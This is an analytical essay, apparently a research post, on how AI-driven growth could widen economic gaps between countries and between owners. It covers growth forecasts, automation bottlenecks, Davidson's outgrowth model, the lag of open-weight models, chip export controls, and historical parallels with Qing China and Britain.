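Nearly all of the fivefold loss comes from assuming 18 percent annual growth and a ten-year delay. Ten years of growth at that rate multiply output by 5.2, and a country that is ten years late misses that increase. If AI added only 2 percentage points to annual growth, the same delay would leave incomes 18 percent lower instead of 80 percent lower.

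The result resembles the original divergence but happens much faster. By Coefficient Giving's rough figures, Mali's income per person was a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is a twenty-fifth now. That gap also widened fivefold, but over two centuries. The countries in the model now produce about a fifth of world output at market exchange rates. Their share would drop to about 5 percent if all other countries adopted AI without delay and growth were otherwise equal.

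The extra gap is permanent if growth stays high everywhere, but the followers catch up again if the leaders slow down. If growth kept accelerating, the gap would widen without limit. Coefficient Giving also considers a future in which poorer countries grow faster than the leaders while growth stays high. To do so, they would have to copy ideas for free, but much of AI's benefit may depend on expensive machines.

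Assuming a fixed delay may overstate how well the follower countries will do. Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft, objected that many countries never completed earlier transitions, and that AI could automate the low-wage factory work through which others caught up. The post concedes that assuming every country finishes the curve is probably too optimistic, and that the argument becomes much weaker if AI automates only office work, since poorer countries could then specialize in physical work.

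The delay could also be shorter, because an AI system that can run a chemical plant would supply some of the competence that did not come with Bombay's imported mill machinery. Coefficient Giving calls this a reason for hope but doubts it is enough to overcome the other obstacles.

Evidence on actual growth is thin. *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies* (Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues, 2025) compares 16 industries in 56 economies between 2022 and 2023. Industries more exposed to AI grew faster in countries better prepared to use it. Relative to the country that gained least, the estimated boost to growth averaged 0.6 percentage points in advanced economies and was about a third smaller in emerging ones. But the data cover a single year, early in the spread of generative AI, and exposed industries such as finance may have outgrown less exposed ones such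 as farming in well-prepared countries for other reasons.

### Forecasts from a tenth of a point to 45 percent

All of this depends on how much AI raises growth, and the forecasts differ by a factor of several hundred. The Council of Economic Advisers lists estimates of how much AI will raise the level of GDP after ten years: 0.9 to 1.6 percent from the economist Daron Acemoglu, 7 percent from Goldman Sachs, and 20 to 45 percent from Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues. The economist Robin Hanson calculated in 2001 that machines able to do every human task would raise the annual growth rate to 45 percent or more.

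In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI experts and people with strong forecasting records to predict American economic growth. The median economist expected 2.5 percent a year in both 2025–29 and 2045–49. They also asked for forecasts assuming that, by 2030, AI would surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks while matching them on cost and reliability. Under that assumption, the economists' median for 2045–49 rose to only 3.5 percent, and the AI experts' to 5.3 percent.

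The highest growth forecasts come from people who expect nearly full automation. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who suggested that growth could reach 30 percent a year or more by the end of the decade. The 18 percent in Coefficient Giving's model comes from a 2024 study by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. In Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075 if AI continues past patterns of automation. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth in their model reaches 13 percent by 2040 and becomes infinite around 2060, according to Bayesian Investor's blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 percent by 2040.

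The table shows what each forecast would mean for a country that got no benefit from AI and kept growing at 2 percent. (For the forecasts of GDP levels, the leader's rate is 2 percent plus the AI effect.)

| Forecast | Leader's growth, percent a year | Years for the other country's relative output to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 2.1 to 2.2 | 440 to 770 |
| Goldman Sachs | 2.7 | 100 |
| Economists in Karger and colleagues, rapid AI progress | 3.5 | 47 |
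| AI experts in Karger and colleagues, rapid AI progress | 5.3 | 22 |
| Aldasoro and colleagues | 3.9 to 5.9 | 19 to 38 |
| Jones and Tonetti, fastest case in 2040 | 13 | 7 |
| Korinek and Suh | 18 | 5 |
| Aschenbrenner | 30 | 3 |
| Hanson | 45 | 2 |

If the economists' forecast for rapid AI progress is right, the relative output of countries that miss the gains entirely would therefore fall roughly as fast as China's did in the nineteenth century, when it halved every 39 years. Even without explosive growth, these countries would lose much of their share of world output over a lifetime.

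So far growth has stayed within its historical range. American output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026 and 2.2 percent in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The average since 1947 is 3.1 percent. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) reports that AI investment contributed a lot to growth, but that its net effect was smaller because much of the equipment was imported.

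The AI investment boost of 1.3 percent a year in early 2025 doesn't rule out the lowest forecasts, although the Council of Economic Advisers says it seems to. Spending on data centres raises GDP during construction, whereas Acemoglu's low estimate is based on what AI adds to productivity afterwards. Present growth is also weak evidence against the highest forecasts, because they depend on a degree of automation that nobody has reached.

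### What each side assumes about bottlenecks

People who expect modest growth think a few tasks will resist automation and hold back the rest. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) summarizes Acemoglu's candidates as tasks that depend heavily on context and have no objective measure of success for an AI to learn from. The paper adds another candidate, the human work of checking what AI has done.

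Jones and Tonetti call such tasks weak links. A simple version of their production function shows why a small one can matter so much. Suppose machines do 90 percent of tasks and people the other 10 percent, and

output = 1 / (0.9/M + 0.1/H)

where M is the amount of machine work and H the amount of human work, both starting at 1. If machines do ten times as much, output rises 5.3-fold. If they do infinitely more, it rises tenfold and stops. It could rise further if displaced workers moved into the remaining tasks, but not without limit.

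Weak links still leave room for fast growth along the way. A tenfold rise spread over 30 years is 8 percent a year, enough to open a wide gap with any country that missed it. And automation has already done a great deal of work in the past. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, American businesses would have lost 87 percent of their productivity growth since then. (They identified the automated tasks by asking ChatGPT, a step they themselves call heroic.)

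Without weak links, growth can be much faster. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews models in which machines can do all work, including building more machines. Even if land and other natural resources limit production, output still grows at the rate of technical progress divided by 1 − α, as in growth accounting, where α is now the share of income that goes to all inputs the economy can produce more of. Today that means capital, which receives about a third of income, so technical progress of 1 percent a year gives growth of 1.5 percent. If machines replaced workers and natural resources kept 5 percent of income, the same progress would give growth of 20 percent. A resource with no substitute could still stop growth, but Trammell and Korinek doubt that one will do so soon.

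AI that improves itself could speed up the change. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, simulate an economy that fully automates software research and 5 percent of research in other sectors. Its growth becomes infinite within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation advances fast enough. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) discusses what might slow that process, including shortages of computing power for experiments and training, and research tasks that still need human judgment. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) finds the evidence on computing power mixed.

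The two sides mostly agree that explosive growth requires machines to do almost everything, including physical work. They disagree about when that will happen and whether firms and governments will allow it. Karger and colleagues find that most of the disagreement among experts concerns the economic effects of very capable AI rather than how soon it will arrive. The economists in their study cited slow adoption, energy, chips and construction, which are good reasons to expect a delay of years. They are weaker reasons to expect growth of only 3.5 percent two decades after machines have surpassed people at most tasks, unless the remaining tasks are very hard to automate or governments restrict automation.

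### What would stay slow

Output can grow only as fast as its inputs. An economy growing at 30 percent a year doubles every 2.6 years and must add power stations and factories at roughly that pace. Explosive growth does not happen in the leading country if construction there stays slow, but if construction stays slow only in the other countries, the gap between them and the leader widens.

Output growth can speed up while generational change, lawmaking and treaty negotiation stay slow, because output does not depend on them in the same way. The table shows how much of its relative output a country would lose during processes of different lengths if the growth gap stayed constant.

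| Process | Years | Percent lost at a gap of 1.8 points | At 10 points | At 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One American presidential term | 4 | 7 | 33 | 70 |
| EU data protection law, from proposal to application (2012–18) | 6 | 10 | 45 | 83 |
| Building the Vogtle 3 nuclear reactor in Georgia (2013–23) | 10 | 16 | 63 | 95 |
| China, from its first defeat to its first reforms (1842–61) | 19 | 29 | 85 | over 99 |
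| UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, from first talks to entry into force (1973–94) | 21 | 31 | 88 | over 99 |
| One generation | 25 | 36 | 92 | over 99 |
| Spread of electric motors through American factories | 40 | 51 | 98 | over 99 |

The figure for electric motors comes from ChatGDP. A government in the nineteenth century could fail to act for 19 years and still keep most of its country's relative position, but with a growth gap of 30 percentage points a year, a government would lose most of that position before the next election.

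Some of these processes could go faster. In March 2020 the US Congress passed, within two weeks, a relief law worth about $2 trillion, and AI can already help draft bills and translate negotiations. But most of the time is spent getting people to agree and waiting for those who don't to leave office, and little of it on drafting. Children will not grow up any sooner, but schooling would limit growth less if machines did most of the work.

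Governments also need time to notice a change in growth. The first official estimate of American growth in the third quarter of 2026, published a month after the quarter ended, was 3.4 percent. A month later, the Bureau of Economic Analysis raised it by 0.9 points. A jump to 30 percent would be obvious despite errors that size, but a rise from 3 to 5 percent would be much harder to recognize. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) shows that quarterly rates have swung between 0.1 and 4.3 percent since the start of 2025. If a government took two years to be sure, its country would lose about 10 percent of its relative output at a growth gap of 5 points, and 45 percent at a gap of 30 points.

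## Whether the precedent fits countries and owners in an AI economy

A country far enough ahead in AI might come to dominate the world economy without attacking anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay by the AI researcher Tom Davidson, examines how this could happen and what might prevent it. Davidson assumes that machines can do all cognitive and physical work, and calls the conclusions speculative.

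### How a lead could widen by itself

Once machines can do all the work, a country can turn output into more workers by building them, and those workers produce more output. In Davidson's model, a country's growth rate therefore rises in proportion to its output:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

where Y₀ is output at the start, t is time in years and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k × Y.

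Suppose Upland's output is 60 and Lowland's is 40, and they start out growing at 3 and 2 percent a year. After 30 years Upland produces 600 and Lowland 100, so Upland's share has risen from 60 to 86 percent. By then Upland is growing at 30 percent a year and Lowland at 5. Three years later Upland's share is 98 percent. (The formula gives infinite output soon afterwards, so it can only describe growth before some physical limit slows it.)

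The fixed-delay formula gives the same result. An economy that is 50 percent larger than another is 14 years ahead of it at 3 percent growth. If both follow the same path until output doubles every two years, the 14-year lead equals seven doublings, and the leader becomes 128 times as large as the other.

### Who could get past half of world output

In this model, countries that trade with each other grow as a unit. The United States produces about a quarter of world output at market exchange rates, so the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world.

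He thinks the United States could get there because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. The ratio of American output to everyone else's is 1 to 3. Multiplying the American side by eight makes it 8 to 3, which would give the United States over 70 percent of world output.

But that eightfold rise runs from 1500 to 1900, and Britain had factories for only the last third of that period. In Maddison's figures, Britain's share of world output roughly tripled between 1700 and 1870, from 2.9 to 9.0 percent, and less than doubled between 1820 and 1870. The table applies each rise to today's economies using Davidson's method, which multiplies the ratio of a country's output to that of the rest of the world.

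| Britain's rise | United States at market rates, percent | United States in international dollars, percent | China in international dollars, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1500–1900 (Davidson) | 73 | 58 | 67 |
| 1700–1870 | 52 | 36 | 45 |
| 1820–1870 | 38 | 23 | 31 |

With the later starting dates, the United States barely passes the halfway mark, and in only one case. But Britain's record isn't an upper limit. The American share of world output rose tenfold between 1820 and 1913, largely through population growth, and a country that could manufacture its workers might achieve the same rise much faster.

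A bloc of countries could start closer to half of world output. Davidson counts the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia as just over half at market exchange rates. But the bloc's members would have some reason to hesitate, because if 51 of 100 equal economies can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the other 25. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together and that a government could stop part of its own country from splitting off.

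### Chips from one Dutch supplier

No country can make advanced chips alone. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the best chips. Davidson imagines a complete break in trade that cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. A leader with more than half of world output would keep its share. Its output would take 37 years to recover at 3 percent growth, about four years at 30 percent, and 19 months if it doubled every year. A fast-growing country could also cut its ties gradually, or threaten a break to get better terms.

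The assumption that everyone loses equally favours the leader. Discussing the essay, Davidson suggested that ASML could demand a large share of the profits, or wait six months and work with the second-best AI company. A critic answered that the leading company could hire ASML's suppliers and build its own machines. Davidson expected this to take many months even with far better engineers, so ASML's bargaining power depends on how soon a second company catches up.

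### Copying at human speed

Davidson is fairly convinced by the objection that followers can copy leaders. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model made similar systems much easier to build, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart to see how it works. Most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are also outside the United States. American AI companies would earn a great deal by selling their services to German manufacturers, for example. Workers at those manufacturers would then build robots in Germany, and the robots would build more robots there. The American government could forbid such sales, but American companies would then lose revenue, and perhaps lose customers to Chinese competitors.

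The critic replied that people need months or years to work out how a new product is made. If AI had sped up the leader's progress a hundredfold, a six-month lead would equal 50 years of ordinary progress, and any copy would be obsolete before it went on sale. Davidson answered that followers would use AI too, and that AI should speed up copying at least as much as invention.

They disagreed mainly about whether followers would have AI nearly as good as the leader's during the fastest period. Davidson granted that Germany might fail to keep up if it had only six-month-old AI. But he thought it could still recover if progress in AI software slowed while the world had years of factory building ahead.

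When Davidson pointed out that the new robots would be made in Europe, the critic answered that Europeans had built plenty of mines and railways in Africa and India. Davidson found the comparison chilling but noted that Germany could tax production on its territory. The critic agreed that such taxes would bring in a substantial part of the profits, if the leading country allowed them. India's history shows that factories in a country strengthen its government only if that government controls its own taxes and courts.

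### How quickly AI spreads in late 2026

The lag of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, behind closed models is one measure of how far followers are behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Five major releases since 2024 were between 64 and 175 days behind when they came out, with no steady trend.

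Other measurements give longer lags:

- Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a research group's collection of its findings, reports an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.
- For cyber capabilities, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compares the Chinese model GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, finds a lag of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten through most of 2025.
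- *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably a better guide to unfamiliar work.

The table shows how many times larger the leader's output would be if the lag in models were the only difference between two countries.

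| Lag | Leader grows 30 percent a year | Output doubles every year | Output doubles every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.07 | 1.2 | 8 |
| 7 months | 1.17 | 1.5 | 128 |
| 10 months | 1.24 | 1.8 | 1,024 |

At 30 percent growth, these lags set a follower back less than the Taiping war set back China. They become overwhelming only if output doubles within months. Davidson's critic expects growth that fast, but Davidson doubts it.

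Withholding a model has not kept its abilities scarce for long. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders in the spring of 2026, because it could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, had similarly strong abilities. But these comparisons start from the date a company made its model public, so a company that uses a much better model internally could be further ahead than they suggest.

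### Export controls on both sides

The machines that run AI are spreading less evenly than the methods for building it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. In 1910 Bombay's mills had the same machines as Lancashire's but produced less per worker. China, by contrast, has AI methods close to the best but about a seventh as much computing power as the United States.

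American policy aims to maintain that difference. The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), but Chinese companies could still rent such chips in other countries. A rule in force since November 2026 restricts this. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to data centres that provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is equal to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022. Most chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences.

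China proposed controls of its own in October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers 23 AI technologies and restricts running certain models overseas, but not selling access to them online. According to Chan (2026), in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, the draft could restrict models with at least 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Kimi K3 exceeds that limit, but the draft exempts technology that is already public, so the open version of Kimi K3 would not be restricted, according to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*.

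Neither government is trying to outgrow the whole world in the way Davidson describes. The American export control agency, BIS (2026), says it wants other countries to adopt American technology for legitimate commercial purposes, and the November rule removed the export category for AI model weights. American policy looks more like the version Davidson considers most likely, in which the United States and its allies restrict chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. Poorer countries outside both camps can still download Chinese models, but would lose access to future ones if Chinese companies stopped publishing them.

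Britain also tried to keep its technology at home. It banned skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of textile machinery until the early 1840s. Workers left anyway, smugglers shipped machines, and Belgium, France and the United States industrialized. Smuggling still happens, and American officials are investigating the Singapore company Megaspeed on suspicion of diverting Nvidia chips to China. But a good mechanic could copy a spinning machine, while only a few factories in the world can make advanced chips, so the controls on chips have a better chance of working than Britain's had, at least until China can make enough of its own.

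A temporary lead could also become permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, and the leading country could claim much of the rest by building in space. Rivals that later matched its technology might find nothing left to claim. China and India could recover because they still had their land and people, but the native peoples of North America had lost most of theirs. Davidson is unsure whether a country with 60 percent of world output could take much more than 60 percent of the resources in space.

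### Owners who spend and owners who reinvest

Companies could also outgrow the world, though Davidson thinks this is unlikely. If one company had sole control of the best AI and owned $1 trillion of machines that doubled in number every month, it would have $512 trillion of them after nine months, more than his estimate of $400 trillion for all the world's productive capital. But even without a monopoly, some owners can lose share to others by spending more than the others do.

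Let two owners each start with $1 million and earn the same return r. One reinvests everything, so that owner's wealth grows at the rate r. The other spends a fraction c of income and reinvests the rest, so

growth gap = r − r × (1 − c) = c × r

An owner who spends a fixed fraction of wealth instead falls behind by that percentage each year, whatever the return. (The table uses continuously compounded rates.)

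| Return, percent a year | Consuming owner spends | Gap, points a year | Relative wealth halves in | Own wealth doubles in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 percent of income | 1.5 | 46 years | 20 years |
| 30 | 30 percent of income | 9 | 7.7 years | 3.3 years |
| 5 | 3 percent of wealth | 3 | 23 years | 35 years |
| 30 | 3 percent of wealth | 3 | 23 years | 2.6 years |

At a 5 percent return, an owner who spends 30 percent of income loses ground to owners who reinvest everything as fast as China lost share of world output between 1820 and 1950. At a 30 percent return, the same owner would fall behind by a factor of ten in 26 years, as China did against the rest of the world over the whole period. But the owner's wealth would still grow more than 200-fold in those 26 years, while China's output barely grew between 1820 and 1950.

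Whether higher returns speed up the loss therefore depends on how spending changes as people get richer. Spending 30 percent of income at a 30 percent return means spending $90,000 in the first year and about $4.9 million in the twentieth. Many people would find other uses for the money before then, and some would reinvest it. If an owner instead spends a constant $30,000 a year, their wealth eventually levels off at 40 percent of the reinvesting owner's when the return is 5 percent, and at 90 percent when it is 30 percent. Higher returns therefore reduce the relative loss for people whose wants are modest and fixed.

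An owner can keep a constant share of the whole economy without keeping up with the thriftiest owner. The share won't fall if the fraction of wealth the owner spends each year is no more than the rate of return minus the economy's growth rate. With a 5 percent return and 3 percent growth, the owner can spend 2 percent of their wealth a year. But if machines did all the work and most owners reinvested nearly everything, growth would approach the return on capital, and almost any spending would shrink an owner's share.

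Land is a partial exception. If land kept a constant share of national income, rents would grow as fast as the economy. A landowner could then spend all the rent without losing share, provided nobody found a cheap substitute for the land.

Differences in returns could matter more than differences in saving rates. If ordinary savers earned 10 percent while the owners of AI companies earned 30, the savers' wealth relative to the owners' would halve every three and a half years, even if the savers spent nothing. Assuming equal returns means assuming that anyone can buy into the fastest-growing companies on the same terms, which is often not true while those companies are private.

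### Claims on someone else's growth

Qing China owned almost nothing in the countries that outgrew it. Chinese families had almost no shares in Lancashire's mills or American railways, so growth there brought them almost no dividends. A lagging country today can buy shares in faster-growing economies. Norway's government fund, for instance, owns about 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares.

Suppose Lowland's economy grows at 2 percent a year and Lowland owns shares in Upland worth a tenth of its GDP. If the shares return 30 percent a year and Lowland reinvests all the returns, after ten years its holding is worth slightly more than a year of Lowland's output. Lowland's share of world GDP still falls, but its people have a growing income from abroad.

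The comparison with China is even weaker for owners who spend from their wealth. Their wealth already consists of claims on the growing economy, and they fall behind because they sell some of those claims or spend the income instead of reinvesting it. A poor country with no savings, or a worker with no capital, is much closer to China's position. Growth that raises share prices may also make shares too expensive for those who don't yet own any.

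Foreign claims also keep their value only if the foreign government honours them. French savers lost most of what they had lent to Russia when the Bolsheviks repudiated its debts in 1918. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russian reserves. A country that protects itself by investing in a rival gains income, but the rival could seize those investments.

### What law can protect

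The comparison with Bengal fails for shareholders in a modern democracy as long as courts stay independent. Bengal's taxpayers could not appeal to an independent court against the East India Company, which controlled both their taxes and an army. A shareholder in a modern democracy can sue a richer one and often win, so their relative wealth can fall without their losing anything they already own.

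Governments may not stay independent if a few owners become rich enough to choose the lawmakers. Even without such influence, governments change property rules when they have strong enough reasons. Japan's landlords had legal title to their land in 1945, but reforms under the American occupation forced many of them to sell it for payments that inflation soon made almost worthless. The landlords were far richer than the tenants who gained, but that did not protect them either.

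India's large share of world output did not protect Bengal from conquest by the East India Company. Treaties and courts protect small countries today only where stronger countries accept their authority.

### If nobody needs the workers

Foreign companies brought their methods to China because they needed its workers. This part of Asia's history gives the most hope to countries falling behind, but it may be the hardest to repeat. If machines could do the same jobs more cheaply, companies would have little reason to train anyone.

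Davidson's German example suggests an intermediate period when AI can design almost anything but still needs people to build it. Wages for physical work could rise sharply then, and countries with many workers could do well. But this period would end as robots improved. A country that taxed the boom and bought capital with the money would keep some of the gains, while one that spent everything would have little to sell afterwards except land and minerals.

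For individuals, labour has been the one asset that nearly everyone has and that the law prevents others from buying outright. An owner who loses half a fortune can usually go back to work. If wages fell below the cost of living, savings would have to cover all future spending, and a family that used them up would have no way to start again.

### Whether a small share could still be enough

Japan secured its independence with under 3 percent of world output, thanks to a capable government, foreign weapons and an ally. How far a small country could repeat this depends on what it needs for defence. If it must match a rival's spending to be safe, a small share of output is too little. A country with 1 percent of a rival's output would have to spend a fifth of that output on defence to match a rival spending 0.2 percent of its own.

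If a country needs only the ability to do unacceptable damage to a rival to be safe, the force it needs may stay fixed while the rival grows. The American economy is roughly 15 times as large as Russia's and perhaps 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, but the United States cannot dictate to either because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson accepted this objection in discussion, but replied that a large enough technological lead might eventually let a country destroy or block its rival's missiles. Cyberattacks may also be cheap for small countries. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for about $1,000 each. This helps a small country threaten others more than defend itself.

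The speed of change matters as much as the share. Japan bought British battleships and studied patents that were decades old, and both were still useful. At 30 percent growth, being six months behind is about the same as being four and a half years behind at 3 percent growth, a gap that a good army can usually survive. If progress were a hundred times as fast as normal, the same six months would leave the army with equipment the equivalent of 50 years out of date.

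Individual owners need a government that protects them and can protect itself, though they don't need armies of their own. If world output grew a hundredfold, 1 percent of it would equal everything the world produces today, so supporting people with small shares would become very cheap. But somebody with power would still have to decide to pay. Britain was growing richer in the 1840s, yet a million people died in the Irish famine under its rule.
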